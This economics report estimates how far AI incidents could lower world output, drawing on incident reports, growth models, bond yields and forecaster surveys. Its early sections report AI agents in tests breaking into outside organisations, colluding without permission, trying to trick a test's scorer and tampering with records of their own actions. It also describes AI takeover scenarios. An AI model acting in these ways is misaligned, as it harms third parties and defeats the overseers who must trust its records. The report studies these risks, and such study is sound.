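In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers broke into a few of the targets and copied private data. Claude made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and closed the attackers' accounts as it found them.

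Anthropic published no estimate of the cost. Stealing information doesn't stop factories from running, so the immediate effect on output was probably close to zero. A chemical company might lose sales years later if a rival used its designs, but the rival's extra sales would offset much of that loss worldwide. Claude also created backdoors into the networks, which are the greater danger because a government could later use them for sabotage.

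### Break-ins during tests

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began as an OpenAI test of hacking skills. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents' main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week later. Axios reported that OpenAI had also missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks and that its agents had reached other outside systems (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

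Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents obtained a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company rebuilt the affected machines and brought in outside investigators. It did not give the cost, which was probably mostly staff time and consultants' fees. The damage could have been much worse if the agents had altered the models that many companies download from Hugging Face to build products, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had.

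Anthropic, like OpenAI, has lost control of a test. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta said in August that its AI had hacked another company. There appears to be no public estimate of what these breaches cost.

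Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that OpenAI's models went rogue. They blame the people who reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and argue that the models followed their instructions. They are right that better isolation would have prevented the breach. But nobody asked the models to attack Hugging Face, or to tamper with the records of their own actions, which METR and Redwood found they had done.

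### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals have used AI far more since then. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes agents that attacked more than 1,200 websites. Some successful intrusions cost about $50. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* says that in November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of which exploited familiar weaknesses. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that, according to India's cyber security agency, AI-assisted attackers had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology companies.

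Thieves stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, the largest known loss of the autumn. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters survey, includes the theft in the wave of AI attacks but doesn't say what part AI played. The sum was twice what Stix and colleagues assumed in their scenario of an AI robbing the financial system. As in that scenario, the theft transferred money without directly reducing production.

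An October attack on ConnectWise, which supplies software for managing other companies' computers, came closest to the failure of a shared supplier. The attackers tried to log in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, according to an FBI warning quoted in Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). The warning doesn't say how many attempts succeeded.

Reuters surveyed 16 technology, insurance and security companies, and most said attacks in October were 30% to 100% higher than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. Rapid7 saw 41% more attacks but no increase in critical incidents, and Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in cases. Security companies benefit when customers are worried, so the reports of no increase deserve some extra weight.

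The survey also found a shortage of people who can repair the damage, which could amplify the losses. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reported that such firms were still at capacity in November. If specialists can help 100 companies a week and the number attacked rises by 40%, from a normal 90 a week to 126, the queue grows by 26 companies a week. After ten weeks, a new victim waits more than two and a half weeks for help, so the total loss rises by much more than 40%.

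### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026 businesses lost access to two of the most advanced AI models with no warning. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, Woodward and Rogoyski report. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

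This was a small natural experiment, because a government order decided which firms lost their AI and when, regardless of how their business was doing. Researchers could compare firms that relied on the two models with similar firms that used a competitor's, before, during and after the 19 days, but no such study appears to exist. Suppose, hypothetically, that the affected firms produced 1% of world output and lost 5% of their production for 19 days. The world would have lost about $3 billion, or 0.003% of a year's output, which is far too little to notice in GDP figures.

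Even a careful study of the three-week suspension would understate the cost of losing AI altogether, because firms could switch to older or competing models and postpone some work. The suspension still shows that one official order can take the same tool away from firms in many countries at once.

AI can also be unavailable to defenders when they need it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model instead.

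### The losses on a logarithmic scale

The most expensive digital failures so far didn't involve AI. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data while posing as ransomware. It spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and reached companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

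On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a company that insures against computer outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

Crime causes larger reported losses each year, but much smaller losses per victim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records about a million complaints and losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than was lost in 2024. The 22,364 complaints involving AI accounted for $893 million of the losses, including $632 million from investment scams. Only 16 of the AI-related complaints concerned ransomware, and they reported no losses.

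One percent of world output is more than 1,000 times the FBI's figure for the cost of crime involving AI.

| | Cost | Position on the scale (log₁₀ of dollars) | Number needed to equal 1% of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime involving AI reported to the FBI, 2025 | $0.9 billion | 9.0 | 1,300 |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | 9.7 | 220 |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6 billion | 9.8 | 200 |
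| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 10.0 | 120 |
| All internet crime reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 10.3 | 57 |
| 1% of world output | $1.18 trillion | 12.1 | 1 |

Not all of these costs are lost output, because they include stolen money and some of the companies NotPetya hit made up lost sales later.

The FBI's totals are also too low because, as CyberScoop points out, they include only what victims report. The ransomware figure of $32 million normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise AI was involved. But even a large undercount would leave the total far below 1% of world output. If every country lost the same share of its output to internet crime as the United States, the world total would be roughly $75 billion, or 0.06% of world output.

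The CrowdStrike outage gives a rough idea of what a much wider failure might cost. Microsoft said fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed. If losses rose in proportion, a fault that crashed every Windows computer would cost at least $540 billion, or nearly 0.5% of world output. This estimate could be too high, because CrowdStrike's customers include many large companies whose computers matter more than most. It could also be far too low, because airlines and banks recovered with help from people whose computers still worked.

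### Contained, or lucky so far

The small losses could mean that defences work. Anthropic shut out the spies, and Hugging Face removed the agents from its network. Rapid7 saw 41% more attacks but no more critical incidents, so the share of attacks that became critical must have fallen by about 29%.

The record also limits how likely a typical break-in is to cause an economic disaster. If n independent break-ins have happened and none has caused a disaster, then with 95% confidence the chance that any one of them does is below about 3/n. After 100 break-ins without a disaster, that limit is 3%. So AI break-ins don't routinely cause economic disasters, but a much smaller chance could still be serious. If attackers broke into 10,000 companies a year and each break-in had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the risk would be about 10% a year. It would take around 300,000 break-ins without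 a disaster to show that the chance per break-in was below 1 in 100,000.

Most AI incidents so far also differ from the kind that could affect the whole economy. The typical break-in affects one organisation, whereas NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both spread through updates to software that many companies used. Even data on thousands of separate break-ins would be little help in estimating how often a shared supplier will fail or how far the damage would spread.

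A few very large events may also account for most of the losses over the long run. Suppose a digital failure costs at least $10 billion about once every ten years, and that the chance of such a failure costing more than x is

($10 billion / x)^α

This is a power law, like the one that roughly fits the economic disasters Barro and Ursúa studied. A smaller α means the largest losses are more common.

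| α | Share of $10 billion failures that reach 1% of world output | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | About 110 years |
| 1 | 1 in 120 | About 1,200 years |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,300 | About 13,000 years |

The estimate of α is based on only ten large failures, so its standard error is about a third of its value, and a true value of 1 could easily produce an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5. A quiet decade is the expected outcome in all three rows. Past failures may also be a poor guide to future ones if AI makes large attacks easier.

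Near misses could help, but only if investigators can work out how close each came to disaster. In the Hugging Face incident, the test's isolation, OpenAI's monitoring and Hugging Face's outer defences all failed. However, Hugging Face's detection worked, and the agents weren't trying to cause damage. An attacker who was trying to would still have had to alter the published models without anyone noticing.

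Luck can also keep a loss small. NotPetya wiped Maersk's records of users and permissions from the company's servers all over the world. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline. Without that copy, Maersk might have taken much longer to recover, which would have raised the total cost of NotPetya.

The losses so far are therefore good evidence that AI incidents don't often cause economic disasters, at least with the models available up to 2026. They are very little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters, which are the ones that could lower world output.

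### What incident data would settle it

A count of attacks can't show which of the two readings is right. Eurasia Review similarly points out that counts of the attack tools visible on the internet don't show how many organisations lost anything. Investigators would need to record how far each attack got, how many organisations it reached, how long they took to recover and how much production they lost.

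| What to measure | If defences are containing attacks | If rare, large events dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that get past each defence | Falls or stays low | Several defences fail together |
| Victims per incident | Nearly always one or a few | A handful of incidents cause most of the harm |
| Time to recover | Stays short when attacks increase | Rises sharply in busy months |
| Largest loss each year | Grows no faster than the typical loss | Grows much faster than the typical loss |

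Some evidence bears on the last row, but it is hard to interpret. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IMF finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are also getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Both trends fit the second reading, but they could also arise because people and companies now use computers and AI far more, which gives rare failures more chances to happen.

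Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their incident data and governments to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. They also propose an anonymous reporting system like NASA's for aviation, which lets pilots report mistakes that didn't cause a crash. Incident data can be very detailed. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of what its agents did and how they reasoned. Few victims of AI-enabled crime could provide similar records, because the attacker has the transcripts.

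Any records of losses from AI incidents would go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so losses from two years ago may reflect attackers much weaker than today's. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so investigators could learn from them before the models changed too much.

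## What growth models and interest rates imply

A disaster too rare to appear in the incident record can still matter more than frequent small ones. Economists compare such risks by their expected loss:

expected loss per year = yearly probability × size of the fall × years it lasts

Suppose a deep disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and lowers world output by 20%, while a shallow one has a 20% chance and lowers it by 0.5%.

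| Disaster | Yearly chance | Fall in output | Years it lasts | Expected loss per year | At 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 20% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.1% of a year's output | $118 billion |
| Deep | 1% | 20% | 1 | 0.2% | $237 billion |
| Deep and lasting | 1% | 20% | 5 | 1% | $1.2 trillion |

On average, the deep disaster causes twice as much loss of output as the shallow one even if output recovers after a year, and ten times as much if recovery takes five years. Experience of a typical decade would suggest that the shallow disaster is worse, because it would happen about twice, while there would be a 90% chance of no deep one.

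Expected loss also counts every lost dollar equally, although a dollar matters more to people when they have less. Economists measure this effect with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. If someone's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes 2^γ times as valuable to them, or twice as valuable if γ is 1 and four times if γ is 2. With γ at 2, losing 20% of consumption is nearly 50 times as bad as losing 0.5%, though the loss is only 40 times as large. Most estimates put γ above 1, and the models below depend heavily on its value.

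### Weitzman's fat tails

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some risks the worst cases can dominate the calculation. He was writing about climate change, but his reasoning applies to any danger with few past cases. With little data, nobody knows how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for that ignorance gives the distribution a fat tail of extreme cases.

Suppose disasters that leave people with a hundredth of their normal consumption are 1,000 times rarer than those that leave them with a tenth, and each further tenfold drop is 1,000 times rarer again. Each drop makes an extra dollar worth 10^γ times as much. If γ is 2, that is 100 times as much, so each drop adds only a tenth as much to the value of protection as the one before, and the total is finite. If γ is 3, each drop adds as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. People would then give up almost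 everything they own to protect themselves against the most extreme disasters. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. But people accept small risks of death for small benefits, such as when they drive to a shop, so they don't treat death as infinitely bad. Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added that the world faces many possible catastrophes and can't spend nearly all its income on preventing each one.

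Weitzman accepted that the infinite answer shouldn't be taken literally and suggested capping the loss at something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends on the cap, which can be arbitrary, as Posner's $600 trillion figure for human extinction shows. Weitzman's argument still shows that an average taken over moderate disasters can be far too low. It doesn't imply that an AI disaster is likely, because it starts from not knowing the probability.

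### Jones's choice between growth and survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. He set out his model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), and *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version in 2024. In the model, people choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ that everyone dies. Another year is worthwhile as long as

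δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and whose year of life economists value at about $250,000.

If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1%, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2%, they should stop at once, because a year of life is already worth six years' consumption, which makes the expected loss 12% of a year's consumption, more than the 10% gain.

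At a risk of 1%, the stopping point depends on γ. As people get richer, extra consumption loses value, so staying alive becomes more valuable relative to it. This happens slowly when γ is 1, and consumption has to rise 55-fold for v(c) to go from 6 to 10. When γ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%.

| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
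|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

So a planner might accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction or refuse nearly all risk, depending on a parameter that describes people's preferences rather than AI.

In a fuller version of the model, all of the extinction risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

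| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption barely raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk, because there is a ceiling on how much better off consumption can make anyone. Longer lives, for example from a cure for cancer, raise the limit much more, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does.

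Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider extinction much worse, which would lower all of these limits. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research reduces the risk.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones's AI either kills everyone at the outset or never does. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider later disasters. They use a tree with four branches: AI that can do all valuable work arrives (probability p₁), it takes over important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), or its goals start out right but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

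p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner also choose values that roughly reproduce the guesses of well-known people in AI, but they present these values as illustrations and decline to predict the total themselves.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways a takeover could go wrong. The AI might not care about people at all, neglect something they need, such as fresh water, or produce something that kills them. Side effects of rapid growth might build up unnoticed. Or the AI might stop working after people had come to depend on it, and they would have to rebuild the economy with their own labour. This last case is the closest to a catastrophic fall in output with survivors, and it resembles the earlier example of switching AI off at a late stage of adoption. But Growiec and Prettner don't estimate how far output would fall.

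Their main calculation compares growth of 30% a year with AI to 1.75% without it, and discounts the future by 3% a year. With γ at 1.5, their preferred value, a planner acting for everyone would accept AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. That limit rises to 45% with γ at 1 and falls to about 0.001% with γ at 2. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with γ at 1.5 would accept AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left.

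That last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9% for the same γ. Most of the gap comes from how the two models value life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their published limits match a calculation in which people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, with γ at 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Putting Jones's value into their formula raises the 0.28% limit to about 16%. The low limit is therefore weak evidence that almost any risk from AI is too much.

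Growiec and Prettner also estimate what people would pay for safety. With γ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less absurd than it sounds, because at 30% growth their standard of living would return to today's level in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. That conclusion is plausible even with a much lower value of life, if the risk is anywhere near 10%.

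But the level of risk is an assumption in both papers. Jones calls his yearly figures of 1% and 2% "completely made up". The papers calculate how much risk would be worth accepting and contain no evidence about how much there is, so they can't show that an AI catastrophe is likely or unlikely.

### How fear changes the safe interest rate

Investors bet money on the future, so the prices they pay might reveal the probabilities that these models lack. The most useful price is the safe real interest rate, the return above inflation on a loan that is certain to be repaid. The closest thing to such a loan is a government bond whose payments rise with inflation, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS).

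Robert Barro, whose work with Ursúa on national disasters supplies the historical data, showed in 2006 how fear of a disaster affects this rate. If the bond keeps paying in the disaster, his formula is approximately

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² − p × (E[(1 − b)^−γ] − 1)

- r is the safe real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, or how much less people value consumption a year from now just because it is later.
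- γ is how fast extra consumption loses value, as before.
- g is the growth of consumption in years without a disaster.
- σ is the standard deviation of that growth, a measure of its ordinary ups and downs.
- p is the yearly probability of a disaster.
- b is the fraction of consumption lost in it.
- E means the average over disasters of different sizes.

Impatience and growth raise the interest rate, because people who would rather spend now, or who expect to be richer later, have less reason to save. Uncertainty lowers it, because people save as a precaution. The last term reflects the fear of disaster, which also lowers the rate. After consumption has fallen by a fraction b, each dollar is worth (1 − b)^−γ times as much to investors, so they pay more today for a bond that will still pay out then and accept a lower return.

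Extinction affects interest rates differently because it leaves nobody to spend the money. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) separates the two cases for this reason. A yearly extinction risk of δ acts like extra impatience and adds δ to the interest rate, whatever the value of γ. If the risk is 1%, lenders want about 1 percentage point more interest each year to make up for the chance that they won't live to spend the money.

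The table shows how a 1% yearly risk changes the safe rate, in percentage points.

| What investors fear | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls by 10% | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| Consumption falls by 20% | −0.25 | −0.56 | −0.95 |
| Consumption falls by 50% | −1.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 |
| Human extinction | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

For example, if ρ is 1%, γ is 2, g is 1% and σ is 2%, the safe rate with no risk of disaster is 2.9%. A 1% yearly risk of a 20% fall lowers it to 2.4%, while a 1% yearly risk of extinction instead raises it to 3.9%.

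The two fears push interest rates in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. Investors who saw a 1% yearly chance of a 20% fall and a 0.56% chance of extinction would accept the same 2.9% rate as investors who feared neither. Normal interest rates are therefore poor evidence that investors aren't worried about a catastrophe.

A government might also fail to repay the bond in full after a disaster. If it repaid only 80 cents in the dollar after a 20% fall, the effect on the interest rate with γ at 2 would shrink from −0.56 to −0.25 percentage points. War and unrest could make even that repayment doubtful.

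### The argument from low long-term rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They consider a good version, in which the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, and a bad one, in which humanity dies out. Expecting either would make people save less, which should raise real interest rates. In their simplest example, with γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

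They also checked whether investors' expectations of growth affect rates. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, they found that higher long-term real rates came before faster growth. The bond data start in 1985 at the earliest, so they contain few separate periods of 10 or 20 years, but forecasts covering 89 countries also supported the link.

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. They thought the first possibility should be taken seriously because markets often combine many people's knowledge well.

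This is good evidence that investors weren't confident transformative AI was coming, but much weaker evidence that they thought it impossible. The next table shows how a 30-year real rate changes, with γ at 2, if investors see a 10% chance of each event and otherwise expect 1% annual growth.

| Event with a 10% chance over 30 years | Change in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| Extinction | +0.35 points |
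| Growth of 30% a year for the last ten years | +0.35 points |
| Consumption ends 20% below its expected path | −0.18 points |

Even a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years could easily have too small an effect on real interest rates to distinguish from their ordinary movements. In 2022 alone, the real yield on ten-year American bonds rose by more than two percentage points, mostly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

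Low long-term interest rates are also not evidence against an AI disaster that people survive, because fear of a war or pandemic that cut output by 20% would lower those rates. This is the biggest gap in the argument as applied to the claim that AI could sharply reduce world output.

### Objections and current rates

Chow and colleagues discuss several cases in which confidently expecting fast growth wouldn't raise rates. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades to life, they may still value an extra dollar highly once they are rich, and so save for that time. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who care mainly about being richer than their neighbours would also have as much reason to save as before if everyone became richer together. And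 if AI might make some people rich and others poor, the fear of ending up poor could outweigh the hope of growth.

Fear of extinction would still raise rates in all of these cases. People might, though, keep saving out of habit, or because only the futures they survive are worth planning for. The formula already gives those futures less weight as extinction becomes more likely, but it assumes that people act on that calculation. Few households seem likely to run down their pensions because of a 1% yearly risk. Professional investors could push rates up on their own, but they lack the usual incentive to correct a market, because a trader who is right about extinction won't survive to collect the profit.

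Expectations about who will own AI could also affect interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much automated labour it controls. Competition for that wealth raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Actual rates are not that high, which suggests that investors don't expect such competition soon or haven't considered it.

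US 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielded roughly 2.5% at the end of 2025, about a percentage point more than in early 2023. Investors' fear of a 1% annual chance of extinction could explain a rise of that size, but so could heavy government borrowing or tighter monetary policy. The yield was still far below what it would be if investors expected explosive growth. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Interest rates were rising in many countries by October 2026, but war had pushed up energy prices and inflation, so the rise may have had nothing to do with AI.

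### Bond yields around AI releases

Changes in interest rates when AI news arrives may be more informative than the level of rates, because most other influences stay the same over a few weeks. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken each release as a sign of explosive growth or extinction.

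The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected general AI to arrive sooner. That makes coincidence less likely, though it doesn't rule it out. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance alone would produce changes this large about 4% of the time on one test and 8% on another, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, the figures are 13% and 15%, too high to be statistically significant.

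In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. It would be odd for investors to conclude from better AI that growth will be slower or that extinction is less likely, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. AI might enrich wealthy households that save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

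Fear of a survivable disaster would also lower yields. With γ at 2, a fall of 0.1 points would imply that a release raised the yearly chance of a 20% drop in consumption by about 0.18 percentage points. If the effect lasted, 30 such releases would raise that chance by more than 5 points, which is implausible, and long-term yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find that changes in uncertainty about consumption seem to play little part. Fear of disaster might therefore explain some of the movement in yields, but probably not most of it.

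One proposed way to separate fear of extinction from other beliefs is to compare the prices of an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day. Extinction would make both worthless, so fear of it should lower both prices by the same proportion. A change in the ratio between the prices must therefore have another cause, such as a new view of inflation or of how poor the survivors of a disaster might be.

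## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Unlike interest rates, which reflect many beliefs at once, surveys can measure beliefs about a single risk. But there appears to be no public forecast of how likely AI is to lower world output by 10% or by any other stated amount. The closest surveys cover disasters that are either too small to matter to the world economy or large enough to kill hundreds of millions of people.

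### The survey of May and June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It covers experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. In February 2026 the panel had 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The round on disasters ran from 19 May to 10 June, and its results are in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

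The institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62%, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

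Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyber attack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The most likely causes of a much larger disaster may be different. A plane crash could kill 50 people, for example, but no transport accident could noticeably lower world output.

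The economic threshold is also low, since $100 billion is 0.08% of a year's world output. No AI incident has cost anywhere near that much, but deaths from AI may already have passed 50, depending on how one counts deaths in war. An expert quoted in NIST's *Global Perspective AI Incident Management* estimated that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The median forecaster evidently didn't count this as an AI-driven event.

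### Slow and rapid AI progress

The institute also asked about a far worse disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people (more than 800 million) within five years. Experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios of what AI can do by 2030.

In Karger and colleagues' slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, but it rarely solves hard scientific problems. In their rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. It can finish years of research in days or months, and robots can do housework and plumbing in any home. Both scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

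| Median expert's probability of the disaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, these figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and half that afterwards. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would ever kill so many people, because governments would act after smaller ones.

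Each row assumes a particular pace of AI progress, so neither is an overall forecast. In February the panel's median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance, moderate progress 50% and slow progress 24%. If the risk with moderate progress falls between the two rows, the overall probability is roughly 2% to 4% by 2050 and 4% to 8% by 2100. These ranges are a rough guide, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

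The median expert gave a 15% chance of a disaster of this size, from any cause, by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Experts attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with 30% of the risk if progress is slow. Some thought AI would become so involved in everything that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. They might count a nuclear war as an AI disaster because AI had advised the generals, while other forecasters would call it a nuclear war.

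### Where a fall in output would lie

Output could fall catastrophically with relatively few deaths. The table shows which thresholds the events from earlier in the report would meet if AI had caused them.

| Event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | More than 10% of humanity dies | World output falls by 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash that kills 60 people | Yes | No | No |
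| Lloyd's extreme attack on payments | Yes | No | Probably not (about 5%) |
| War over Taiwan that stops all production needing chips | Yes | No | Yes (12% or worse) |
| Shutdown of firms that run themselves | Yes | Not unless famine follows | Yes (15%, by assumption) |
| Virus that kills a quarter of humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes (16% or more) |

The survey puts loose upper and lower limits on the probability of a catastrophic fall in output. Any event that lowered world output by 10% would cost far more than $100 billion, so a consistent forecaster can't think it more likely than a disaster costing at least $100 billion. The deaths of a tenth of humanity would very probably cause a catastrophic fall, so the probability of those deaths sets a rough lower limit. The standard formula used for the Black Death gives a drop of only 6% from the loss of workers, but the 1918 influenza lowered output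 by more than four times what that formula predicts. If the same multiple applied to the loss of a tenth of humanity, output would fall by over 25%.

A forecaster who held the median expert's views would therefore put the chance of a catastrophic fall by 2050 between 1% and 62% with slow progress, or between 5% and 62% with rapid progress. These ranges are too wide to be much use. The 62% limit also doesn't hold if AI only contributes to a disaster, because forecasters might not count the disaster as AI-driven. An example is a war that results from bad AI advice in a crisis.

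Other surveys leave the same gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks, and the experts gave each more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be above 70%. But the risks overlap, and "catastrophic" can include harms much smaller than the collapse of the world economy. The top category on the severity scale in NIST's document covers losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. In a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about AI cyber attacks on infrastructure, a loss of more than $1 million is enough to count as a disruption.

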